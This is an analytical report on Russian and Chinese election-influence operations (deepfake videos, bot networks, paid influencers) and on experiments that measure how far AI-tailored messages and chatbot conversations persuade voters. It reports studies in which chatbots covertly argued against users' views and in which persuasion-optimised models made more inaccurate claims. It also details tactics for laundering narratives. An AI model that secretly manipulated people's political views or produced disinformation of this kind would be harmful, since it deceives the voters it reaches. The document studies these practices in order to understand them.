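In early September 2026, Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, reported finding videos in which deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urged Americans not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *Deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026). Bots from the Matryoshka network posted the videos on X under the logos of real news outlets, along with false accusations against American politicians.

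The network had been using celebrities for years. Michigan Public's *This is what Russian propaganda looks like in 2024* (2024) describes a fake Netflix documentary in which an AI copy of Tom Cruise's voice disparaged the International Olympic Committee. On 4 and 5 November 2024, the last two days of the US presidential campaign, accounts on X spread videos about supposed election fraud. One contained a possibly AI-generated recording in which FBI director Christopher Wray appeared to tell a radio station that voter fraud had overwhelmed the bureau. DFRLab's *Chinese bot network is amplifying Russian disinformation about the US election* (2024) notes that the posts closely resembled Matryoshka's earlier ones. The use of Chinese bots does not prove that Beijing and Moscow were cooperating, since bot networks are often for hire.

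AI has helped these operations produce more material faster. Graphika, a company that analyses online communities, reviewed seven influence campaigns in *Cheap Tricks* and found that quality and sophistication remained low, although many researchers had expected otherwise when AI tools became widely available.

Matryoshka does choose one audience carefully. Recorded Future (2024), a cybersecurity company, found that the operation emails fake news and fake fact-checks to journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The operators target these people because they can publicize a story, even by debunking it.

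There is less evidence that the network chose which voters saw the celebrity videos. De Niro, Roberts and Cher have all publicly supported Democrats, so the makers may have picked them because Democratic voters would listen to them, which would be a crude form of tailoring. But bots seldom have many real followers, so the videos may have reached few of the intended voters.

### Inflated view counts

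Matryoshka's posts on X show tens or hundreds of thousands of views, but Bloomberg reported that fake engagement had inflated these figures, according to Meduza. A clip can reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more, with hardly any likes or shares. A video with a real audience usually keeps gaining views for a while as people respond to it and share it.

Engagement figures like these are easy to buy. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, tested the market for fake engagement on seven platforms. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 likes, views and other interactions. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts the researchers identified, the highest rate in any of the centre's tests, but the service remained cheap.

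Operators may inflate view counts to make a clip appear popular to X's users or its ranking system. They may also want to impress whoever pays them, as KGB officers did when they reported the success of their own campaigns. Either way, the view count on a Matryoshka video is not a reliable measure of how many Americans watched it.

### Storm-1516 in the Texas Senate race

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the vote, an X account posted two videos containing a false accusation against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), the account was about a month old and had few followers. Its profile gave its location as the United States, but X had flagged that it might be using a proxy, which can hide a user's location.

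A network of 15 accounts shared the post immediately. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, flagged them as bots. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos in new posts. Researchers had seen all three spread earlier stories from Storm-1516, and one had advertised for paid partnerships on X. Other accounts then pasted the large accounts' posts into replies to politicians and journalists.

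The new posts hid the video's origin. Followers of the large accounts saw a familiar name and had no reason to look for the month-old account behind the video. The advertisement for paid partnerships suggests that the operators paid for these posts, but nobody has published proof.

By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts. One of the videos received about 857,000 views in its first 24 hours, according to Alethea, a company that tracks online threats. Meduza, citing NBC News, reports more than 1.3 million views for a single post. These counts may be more genuine than Matryoshka's, because accounts with large followings drew some of the views. However, X counts views rather than people, and it counts views by bots the same as views by voters.

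Removal was also incomplete. On 27 October the Associated Press still found copies of the Texas material and of a similar video from Ohio, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The Ohio video imitated a newscast, attacked the Democratic Senate candidate Sherrod Brown, and used photographs of his former staff. One of them, a former intern, said the claims it attributed to her were "completely made up".

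Linvill told NPR that Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to give them someone else's face. Graphika judged that AI had probably helped create the Texas videos. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, reached a similar conclusion and called the Ohio video a "fairly low-tech fake".

In the Texas video that the Associated Press described, a supposed acquaintance of Talarico makes the accusation, so the operators did not have to imitate the candidate. Voters know how a famous politician looks and talks, but they have no memory of an obscure accuser to compare with the fake. The accusation is also harder to refute than a fake speech, because a politician can often show that a speech never took place, whereas Talarico's campaign had to persuade people that an event in his past had never happened.

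### How firmly investigators attribute the midterm videos

*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* sets out a framework that separates technical evidence, such as websites and servers, from evidence about how accounts behave and evidence about the wider context. Investigators using it then state their confidence and judge how far a government is responsible.

The public evidence on the Texas videos is mostly behavioural. The methods match Storm-1516's, and Linvill found that accounts sharing the new videos had shared the group's earlier ones. He concluded that the Texas and Ohio videos were "likely" products of the same network. Graphika and Alethea also attributed the Texas videos to Storm-1516. Shared promoters are weaker evidence than a shared server, because an influencer who sells posts can sell them to more than one customer.

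Meduza reports that researchers have linked the Storm-1516 network to Russian military intelligence. Researchers have connected John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, to 167 websites that posed as American local news outlets. He denies any link to the Russian government and told NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, that he had never heard of Storm-1516.

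American officials have said little in public. On 21 October Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, described a classified assessment of foreign influence on the midterms. They said Russia was trying to harm Democrats and weaken confidence in the vote. NPR reports that they also said Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. Both hedged about how explicit the Kremlin's actions had been, according to Matishak (2026) in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*.

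Congress received the assessment at about the time the Texas videos appeared, so it probably did not cover them. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) also covers the wider campaign, relaying a September New York Times report that cites intelligence assessments and current and former officials. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not answer the Associated Press's questions after the Trump administration cut back federal work on foreign influence. The Russian embassy did not immediately respond either, but has previously denied Russian interference.

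Investigators can therefore be very confident that the Texas videos are fake and fairly confident that Storm-1516 made them. Outsiders cannot check the evidence that a Russian government agency gave the orders.

### Doppelganger's ads and voter groups

In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 internet domains that the Doppelganger operation had used. According to the department, Russian companies ran the operation under the direction of Russia's presidential administration. They drew people to fake news sites through influencers, paid social media ads and accounts that posed as Americans, and they made some of the ads with AI tools. The operation also targeted Germany, Mexico and Israel.

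The department supported the seizure with an affidavit, a sworn statement that quotes the operators' meeting notes and project proposals. The affidavit has not been tested at trial, but the operators wrote the records for their own use, so the records are better evidence of intent than guesses based on the content of posts.

One proposal, the Good Old USA Project, aimed to convince Americans that Ukraine could not win its war against Russia and that the United States was spending too much on it. The Record's *DOJ seizes dozens of domains used in Russian influence campaigns* lists the groups it named:

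- voters in the swing states of Nevada, Georgia, Arizona, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin
- Americans of Hispanic descent
- American Jews
- gamers and users of Reddit and message boards such as 4chan, whom the planners called the "backbone" of right-wing trends

Axios' *Russia backed widespread election interference scheme, DOJ says* (2024) adds residents of conservative states, from a section of the document headed "Target Audiences".

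These groups are large. The six swing states alone have about 50 million residents, so the list is closer to an ordinary campaign's targeting than to microtargeting. An operator would also have to reach the groups in different ways. An advertiser can select a state directly, but would have to guess who is Jewish, as the Internet Research Agency guessed in 2016 who was Black. Reaching 4chan users requires no advertising data, because anyone can post there.

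The records also don't establish how much of the plan reached voters. The Russian contractors had a reason to promise more than they could deliver, and naming Hispanic Americans in a proposal does not prove that any ad reached them. By contrast, Facebook supplied the settings of the ads that ran in 2016, but investigators had to infer much of the strategy from them. Doppelganger also bought Facebook ads in Europe, and Meta's ad review failed to stop many of them.

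Doppelganger meets the conditions of a foreign actor and deliberate targeting, but not the condition of synthetic media, because using AI to help make an ad is different from making a candidate appear to say something false. Descriptions of the case mention cloned websites and fake American personas, but no deepfake of a candidate.

### Moldova and Germany

Reporters from the Romanian investigative outlet Context.ro found a network of 128 TikTok accounts that spread Russian disinformation before Moldova's September 2025 parliamentary elections, according to EDMO's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections*. About 2,000 of the network's clips, a third of the total, contained disinformation or inflammatory claims, such as a claim that the government would cancel the elections.

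The accounts also commented on each other's videos. One posted 140 comments in a few weeks, almost half of them on two accounts that published AI-made videos. Recommendation systems can treat comments as a sign of interest, so the operators were trying to get TikTok to show their videos to more people without paying for ads.

Storm-1516 may have been active in the same election. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* describes behaviour "consistent with" the network. This is a weaker claim than attribution because a different operator could copy the network's methods. Influencers, anonymous "news" accounts, and parody or fan accounts usually spread Storm-1516's stories first.

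DFRLab's *Foreign and domestic* (2026) found that the Russian operation in Moldova reached a wide audience despite the authorities' attempts to limit it. The governing pro-European party still kept its majority. The same review found coordinated advertising on Facebook in Georgia, where both local and foreign actors exploited the platform. This makes it hard to tell which ads served a foreign government.

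Matryoshka altered a real video of a French academic, a private person, using voice cloning to make her appear to discuss the German elections, according to WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. An academic looks like an independent expert, and few Germans would have known her real voice. The network shares its AI-made material on more than 600 Telegram channels and through bots on X and Bluesky. In May 2025 researchers also found 13 TikTok accounts, whose videos got 3 million views before TikTok demoted them.

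In December 2025 the German government publicly accused Russia of using Storm-1516 to influence the February 2025 federal election. This official accusation is a stronger public attribution than the Texas videos have received. According to Meduza, researchers have also accused Storm-1516 of interfering in elections in Hungary and France. None of these accounts describes the operators paying to show a deepfake to selected voters.

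### GoLaxy's profiles of American politicians

Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. GoLaxy had built data profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress (a little over a fifth) and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders, according to DiMolfetta in *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda*. The company also appeared to be tracking thousands of right-wing influencers.

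In September 2025, Vanderbilt University announced the release of nearly 400 pages of GoLaxy documents so that other researchers can check its reading of them (*Vanderbilt Institute of National Security to release GoLaxy documents*, 2025). Militarnyi's *Researchers Uncover Chinese Company Using AI for Propaganda* reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, and that the company works with senior figures in China's intelligence services, Communist Party and armed forces. The Vanderbilt researchers concluded that GoLaxy had run influence campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan with a system called GoPro, which distributes material on social media. GoLaxy told The New York Times that it had done no work on Hong Kong or on elections.

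GoLaxy's profiles are relevant to audience selection, although they covered leaders and commentators, not ordinary voters. A government that wants a particular law to fail may gain more by influencing 20 legislators than 20,000 citizens. *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that China has typically focused on candidates in lower-profile races who criticise its government. Profiles of individual lawmakers would suit that approach.

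The published accounts do not describe GoLaxy using its profiles of Americans in a campaign or making deepfakes of the people in them. Profiles like these can be used for ordinary political research as well as propaganda, and lobbying firms also keep files on legislators. The documents are evidence of preparation, but they may also have been meant to promote the company's products.

### Influencers in place of targeted ads

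Storm-1516 targets an audience by choosing influencers who already reach it. Linvill compares this to a company paying an influencer to recommend its shoes. He told NPR that the influencers belong to the audience they address and know how to give it "a message that they want to hear".

*Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) describes the wider process as narrative laundering. As with dirty money, the operators place a story somewhere obscure, then pass it through intermediaries until its origin is hard to see, and finally real people repeat it as their own. In the AIDS campaign that the title refers to, widely known as Operation Infektion, the KGB's intermediaries were an Indian newspaper and a retired biologist, while Storm-1516 uses fake news sites, bots and influencers.

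The content also has to suit the influencer's followers. In Lawfare, the Clemson team analyses a Storm-1516 video made for supporters of Donald Trump, which shows masked men in unmarked uniforms and no landmarks that would reveal their location. The message was short and simple and confirmed what its audience was anxious to believe. The operators could tailor it with a general idea of what Trump's supporters feared, without using personal data.

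Paying for an existing audience is quicker than building one. The Internet Research Agency spent months or years gathering followers for pages such as Army of Jesus. In 2024 US prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly sending almost $10 million to a content company in Tennessee, according to the German Marshall Fund's *DOJ vs. Doppelganger*. The sum is about 100 times what the Internet Research Agency spent on its Facebook and Instagram ads.

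The company, Tenet Media, hired six commentators. The Sun Journal reported that RT allegedly directed well-known ones to promote Tenet's videos from their personal accounts, which had millions of followers. Several of the commentators said they had been deceived about the source of the money. The operation didn't need deepfakes because followers saw real Americans expressing mostly their own views, which is more convincing than a fake American.

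Paying an influencer also leaves less evidence than buying an ad, because a private payment for a post may not appear in any archive. But the post is public, unlike a dark ad, so researchers identified the Texas videos within days.

Influencers are also an imprecise way to target voters. Their followers share an outlook but may live in any state or country, and the platform decides which of them see a given post. NPR describes the three accounts in the Texas case as having large followings but does not suggest that most of their followers were Texan. Most followers of a conservative influencer would not have voted for a Democrat anyway, so a fake about Talarico could not lose him many votes among them.

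The operators may aim to reinforce beliefs or affect turnout rather than change minds. Linvill said it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, but propaganda can reinforce beliefs. Lisa Kaplan, founder of Alethea, thinks the last posts before an election are meant to affect turnout by stirring anger or fear. A fake that makes a candidate's opponents angrier could bring more of them to the polls.

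Foreign operations may also aim to change what people talk about. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interviewed Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren about their study of 11 false Storm-1516 stories, which accused the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, of corruption and luxury spending. Each story contained a distinctive word that people had hardly ever used about him, such as "yacht" or the name of a jeweller. The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained that word. The share was close to zero before a story appeared and averaged about 8 percent in the week after.

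This measure is clever because it needs only counts of posts, not users' private data. Linvill argues that such a share matters even if nobody changes their mind, since politicians may take the conversation on X for public opinion. But the count includes people who mocked or debunked the story, and possibly bots. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which probably did better than obscure ones. The 8 percent average is therefore probably too high for a typical Storm-1516 fake. The study also does not cover elections.

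### Operations nobody detected, and effects on votes

This section includes only operations that were detected, and public campaigns are the easiest to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foreign governments ran ten campaigns through public posts and ten through dark ads, and that investigators found nine of the public campaigns and one of the dark-ad campaigns. Readers of the published record might conclude that operators prefer public posts by nine to one, even though they had used both methods equally. A deepfake shown to a few thousand selected voters is the kind of operation most likely to be missing from the record. As with the 2019 European election, the lack of a confirmed case is better evidence about widely seen deepfakes than about ones shown to small audiences.

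The monitoring published since the midterms provides little evidence about effects on votes. *After the Vote*, by Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful online content, describes thousands of accounts that treated real power cuts and machine errors on election day as signs of fraud. The rumours faded after Trump said he was willing to accept the results. Russian attacks on Democrats clearly did not stop the party from winning both chambers of Congress and doing better than the polls had predicted, but they could still have cost individual candidates some votes.

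The Texas post may have had only a small direct effect. If its 1.3 million views came from 1.3 million different Americans spread evenly across the country, about 120,000 of them would have been in Texas. If the video swayed half a percent of those viewers, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be 600 people in a state where about 8 million voted in the 2022 midterms. This rough estimate leaves out copies, news coverage and conversations, and a targeted campaign could have reached more Texans with the same number of views.

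Nobody can check the half a percent figure from case reports. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, too many factors drive voters' behaviour for anyone to isolate the effect of one operation, so US government investigations have focused on how common such operations are and how they work.

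## Experiments on tailored political messages

Researchers run experiments to measure how much a message persuades the people who see it. They recruit participants, usually through an online survey company, and ask what they think about an issue. A computer then randomly assigns participants to a group that gets a persuasive message or a control group that gets nothing or reads about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions again. Because the groups are random, they should be alike in other ways, so a clear difference in their final answers is probably an effect of the message.

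An experiment on tailoring needs one group that gets a tailored message, one that gets an untailored message on the same issue, and one that gets no message. A good message may persuade people more than no message does, even if tailoring adds nothing. The gain from tailoring is the difference in effect between the tailored and untailored messages.

Researchers often report these gaps in percentage points, but the figure depends on how they measure opinion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot argued against people's views on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. One conversation moved the average answer by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Measured by the share of people who backed a payment of $1,500 a month, the effect of the same conversation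 was 21 percentage points. Figures from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Early results

In 2020 the political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published the results of 59 experiments on campaign advertising. The effects were small regardless of the context, message, sender or viewer. This is evidence against tailoring, but party was the only viewer trait they compared, and Republicans and Democrats are both very mixed groups.

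In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested messages in advance and used machine learning to choose the ones likely to work best on particular kinds of people. The benefit depended on the issue. According to Velez and colleagues, even randomly chosen messages moved opinion on a universal basic income, while opinion on an immigration policy shifted clearly only with microtargeting. Tailoring may therefore help most on issues where untailored messages have little effect.

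Language models then made it possible to write a separate message for every participant. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts inserted participants' data into GPT-4's prompts during the survey, so that the model wrote each message on the spot. They found no advantage for tailoring, but later stressed that they had tested one model and one way of prompting it, so their result might be a lower bound.

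Other researchers did find a benefit from tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages influenced people significantly more than unmatched ones. In the same year, Simchon and colleagues found a small advantage for political ads matched to personality.

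In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had the model debate people. GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, according to the summary in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to people's physical reactions. GPT-4 may argue better than most people even without that information, so isolating the effect of the information requires a comparison with the same model given no personal data.

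### The largest test of personalisation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments on the question, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They tested 19 language models on 707 political positions. British adults rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

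Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. The combined total in the abstract, 76,977, includes some people more than once, and only 42,357 different people took part. The repeats do little to distort the comparisons, because the researchers assigned people at random in each study.

The experiments tested three ways of personalising the conversations. In the first study, the model received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. The second study also used models trained on past conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI. The third method used the same data to help choose the most persuasive reply at each turn. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95 percent range 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. None of the methods added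 more than one point.

The table compares this gain with others from the same experiments. Post-training is further training that shapes a model's answers after it has learned from a large amount of text. A reward model is a second model that scores 12 or 20 possible replies for persuasiveness so that the system can send the best one. Each percentage is the gain divided by the effect without the change.

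| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) | Gain in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 | 41 |
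| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI will become more persuasive mainly through post-training and better instructions, and less through personalisation or larger models. The case for better instructions is strong, since anyone can tell a model to use facts. The evidence for post-training is less consistent, because a reward model made open-source models much more persuasive but added only 0.6 points to commercial ones, not much more than personalisation did. The largest gain came from OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o, which outsiders cannot see.

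Experiments with chatbot conversations may also understate the value of personal data. After a turn or two, most participants have explained what they think, and any chatbot can respond to that, so even the "generic" conversations were partly tailored. A video or printed ad cannot adapt to the viewer's replies, so knowing the viewer beforehand could matter more.

Still, a 5 percent gain is far smaller than the doubling assumed in the invented example for the amplification claim. With that gain, twenty tailored versions would move 5,250 people, compared with 5,000 for a single video.

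The reward model also matters to foreign operators because it can make a small open-source model more persuasive. In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that it raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of this size can run on a laptop, where no company could cut off the user as OpenAI cut off the Iranian operation in 2026.

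### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

Models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. They had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim for accuracy, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

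Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts in its arguments, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. The newer post-training that made GPT-4o much more persuasive also cut the share of accurate claims by about 13 points.

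The researchers then estimated what an operator could achieve by combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal data. The estimated effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average conversation. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.5, and the inaccurate share rose from 16 to 30 percent. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about one.

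In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open-source model to make information up. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The researchers therefore think the errors are more likely a by-product of producing so many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

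The test is a weak guide to the effect of deliberate lies, though, because telling the model to fabricate barely changed how much it got wrong. False statistics about housing or taxes are also very different from an invented scandal. It matters more to a foreign operator that inaccuracy did not stop the models from persuading people. An anonymous operator has much less to lose from errors than a domestic party, which risks embarrassment when a journalist catches its chatbot in one.

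### One generic message against tailored and interactive ones

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailoring and conversation directly with a single generic message. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against whatever position each participant had started with, in one of four ways:

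- a single generic message
- a single message written for the participant, using details such as age, religion, occupation and party
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from therapy in which the model asks questions that help people to find their own reasons to change

The generic message, the tailored message and the argument all moved opinions by similar amounts. The interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on views of immigration. Argyle and colleagues had expected the generic message to have the smallest effect and the interview the largest. The effects they did find were between 2.5 and 4 points, and willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the message's position rose by a similar amount.

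This result is compatible with the small gain from personalisation in the Science experiments. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points. They would have needed roughly 12 times as many people to detect it reliably, because halving the difference an experiment can detect requires four times the sample.

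The researchers also checked how GPT-4 had used the personal details. The tailored messages were worded differently from the generic ones, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments overlapped strongly, so the model had mostly presented the same case in a different way. The researchers wanted this because it let them test the effect of presentation alone. But they did not test tailoring in which a party makes different promises to different groups, such as higher wages to workers and lower sales tax to pensioners.

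### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a paper on charity appeals, cites Matz and colleagues as evidence that people perceive personalised content as more persuasive. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people who like a message more do not necessarily change their minds because of it. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, but did not consistently change whether they donated.

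The studies also tailored messages to different kinds of personal data. Matz et al. and Simchon et al. used psychological traits and found a benefit, while the researchers who found none relied mainly on demographic and political facts. Personality may be a better guide than age or income to how someone likes to hear an argument. But the studies also used different issues, models and measures, so the type of personal data may not explain the difference in results.

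A message tailored to the wrong person can do worse than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* compared generic donation appeals with appeals tailored to the reader and appeals tailored to someone else. The matched appeals raised more money than the generic ones in one study but not in the other. The mismatched appeals did worst in both studies.

Tailored messages also have to outperform generic ones, which language models already write well. Hackenburg and colleagues tested moral reframing, in which the model connects a position to its audience's core values. This was significantly less persuasive than simply telling the model to "Be as persuasive as you can". They warn that the result applies to moral reframing by AI, and that people may do it better.

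The studies also disagree about whether conversation persuades people more than a single message. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage, but in the Science experiments GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by 2.9 points more in conversation. GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9 points with a message and by 3.6 points more in conversation. Length may explain the disagreement, since the conversations in Argyle and colleagues' experiments lasted a few minutes at most. A month after the longer conversations in the Science experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

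### From opinions to votes

Before the March 2018 municipal election in Utrecht, Dutch researchers tested tailored messages on voters. They visited participants at home and asked how important six local issues were to them and how likely they were to vote for each of three parties. A few days before the election, they posted a card to people who leaned towards the Labour Party (PvdA). The card looked like the party's own campaign material and dealt with the issue the person cared about most. People who worried about crime, for example, read about a safe neighbourhood. A control group got no card.

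After the election, people who had received a card rated their likelihood of voting for the party 6.39 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.35 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. But only seven of the 51 people who got a card said they had voted for the party, compared with six of the 35 who didn't get one.

The experiment was too small to show whether the cards won any votes, particularly with 16 parties competing. Its participants were also unusually well educated, as about nine in ten had a degree. More basically, nobody received a generic card, so the higher ratings could be an effect of tailoring or of getting any card from a party they already liked.

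*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour in two studies with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had chatted about something neutral.

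The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few combinations, the data cannot rule out a moderate link. Still, supplying facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures. Conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while their effect on signatures was mostly among existing supporters.

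Hackenburg and Hewitt's team argue that researchers should repeat comparisons, such as personalised against generic messages, with behaviour as the outcome. This matters for foreign operations that aim to affect turnout, because the small gain from personalisation in the Science experiments was in agreement. Tailoring could have a larger or smaller effect on whether people vote. A petition is also an easier test of behaviour than an election, because signing takes a minute and voting may take an hour.

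### Hidden senders and false stories

Most participants in these experiments knew that they were in a study, and the consent form for the Science experiments told people that they might talk to an AI model. A foreign operator would hide its identity and its aim. Knowing that AI wrote a message seems to make little difference. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written policy messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Messages labeled as AI-written did about one point worse than similar messages labeled as human-written, a difference that was not statistically significant. A label naming a foreign government might well matter more, but the researchers did not test one.

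Velez and colleagues tested hidden persuasion over a longer period. They built a chatbot and gave registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to it, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, some of them had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. This is a very simple form of tailoring, since the direction of the argument depended on what each person had said before.

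Support for the payment moved by about 1 point in the intended direction, with a likely range from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economic topics. People who did encounter the argument changed their views much less than those who had one open conversation about it. Users of the secretly persuasive chatbot also rated it more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

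These results are most relevant to a government that secretly influences a popular chatbot. The operators of a fake news site or an influencer network can state their claim outright and hide only who is behind it, so they do not have to wait for a chance to make it. But they cannot count on nine minutes of a reader's attention.

The experiments also differ from foreign operations in content. The researchers mostly tested arguments about policy, whereas a deepfake usually attacks a person. Their tailored messages were text, so they did not test whether a familiar face or voice would make tailoring more effective. They had no reason to invent events, and university ethics committees would limit how far they could deceive voters about a real candidate during a campaign.

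### Choosing the audience in a live advertising system

The experiments tested messages on people who were sure to see them, and none let an advertising platform decide who saw a message. The Utrecht researchers also wanted to show their messages on Facebook, but their attempt to buy ads aimed at the participants failed, so they could report only on the cards sent by post. On a real platform, the auction might have shown the ads mainly to people who already agreed with them, a pattern Ali and colleagues found in 2019, and many users would have scrolled past.

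Random assignment also excludes audience selection, because everyone in the sample is equally likely to get the message. Results for particular groups suggest how much selection could add. In the Science experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an average conversation moved participants by 9.4 points overall and those who initially disagreed by 15.2 points. This 5.8-point difference is more than 13 times the gain from personalisation.

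An operator could not count on getting the full effect. People who disagree have more room to move on a scale of 0 to 100, but outside a paid survey they are probably the most likely to ignore the message. In the petition experiments, people who already supported the cause were the most likely to act. An operator who wants to change opinions would therefore target opponents, while one who wants to raise turnout would target supporters. Choosing the right people might achieve more than rewriting the message for each of them.

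## Experiments on political deepfakes

Most experiments on deepfakes involve no audience selection or tailoring. They measure how a deepfake affects an ordinary viewer, and targeting would have to increase that effect.

Three questions matter in these experiments: whether viewers believe the fake, whether it changes their opinion of the politician, and whether that change survives a correction or the passing of a few days. The answers can differ, because a viewer may recognise a forgery and still think less of the politician, or believe it and forget it within a week.

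### False clips of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma

Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer, Marina Tulin and Tom Dobber asked all three questions in one experiment, published in *Communication Research* as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). According to Petrova's article for the psychology news site PsyPost, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), they recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021 and surveyed them three times within a week. Participants watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appear to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme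 speech against immigrants.

Viewers in both countries rated the deepfakes as far less believable than the genuine addresses. The speeches contradicted what the two politicians stood for, actors imitated their voices, and the picture had small flaws. Opinions of both politicians still fell, most of all among people who had supported them. People who already disliked them had little room to lower their opinions. This counts against the prediction that motivated reasoning would protect a politician from losing supporters, though it doesn't prove that supporters are easier to influence than undecided voters.

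The Pelosi clip lowered Americans' opinion of her but did not make them more sympathetic to the riot. Watching it twice lowered their opinion further without making the clip more believable. By the last survey, five days after the first, opinions of both politicians had mostly recovered.

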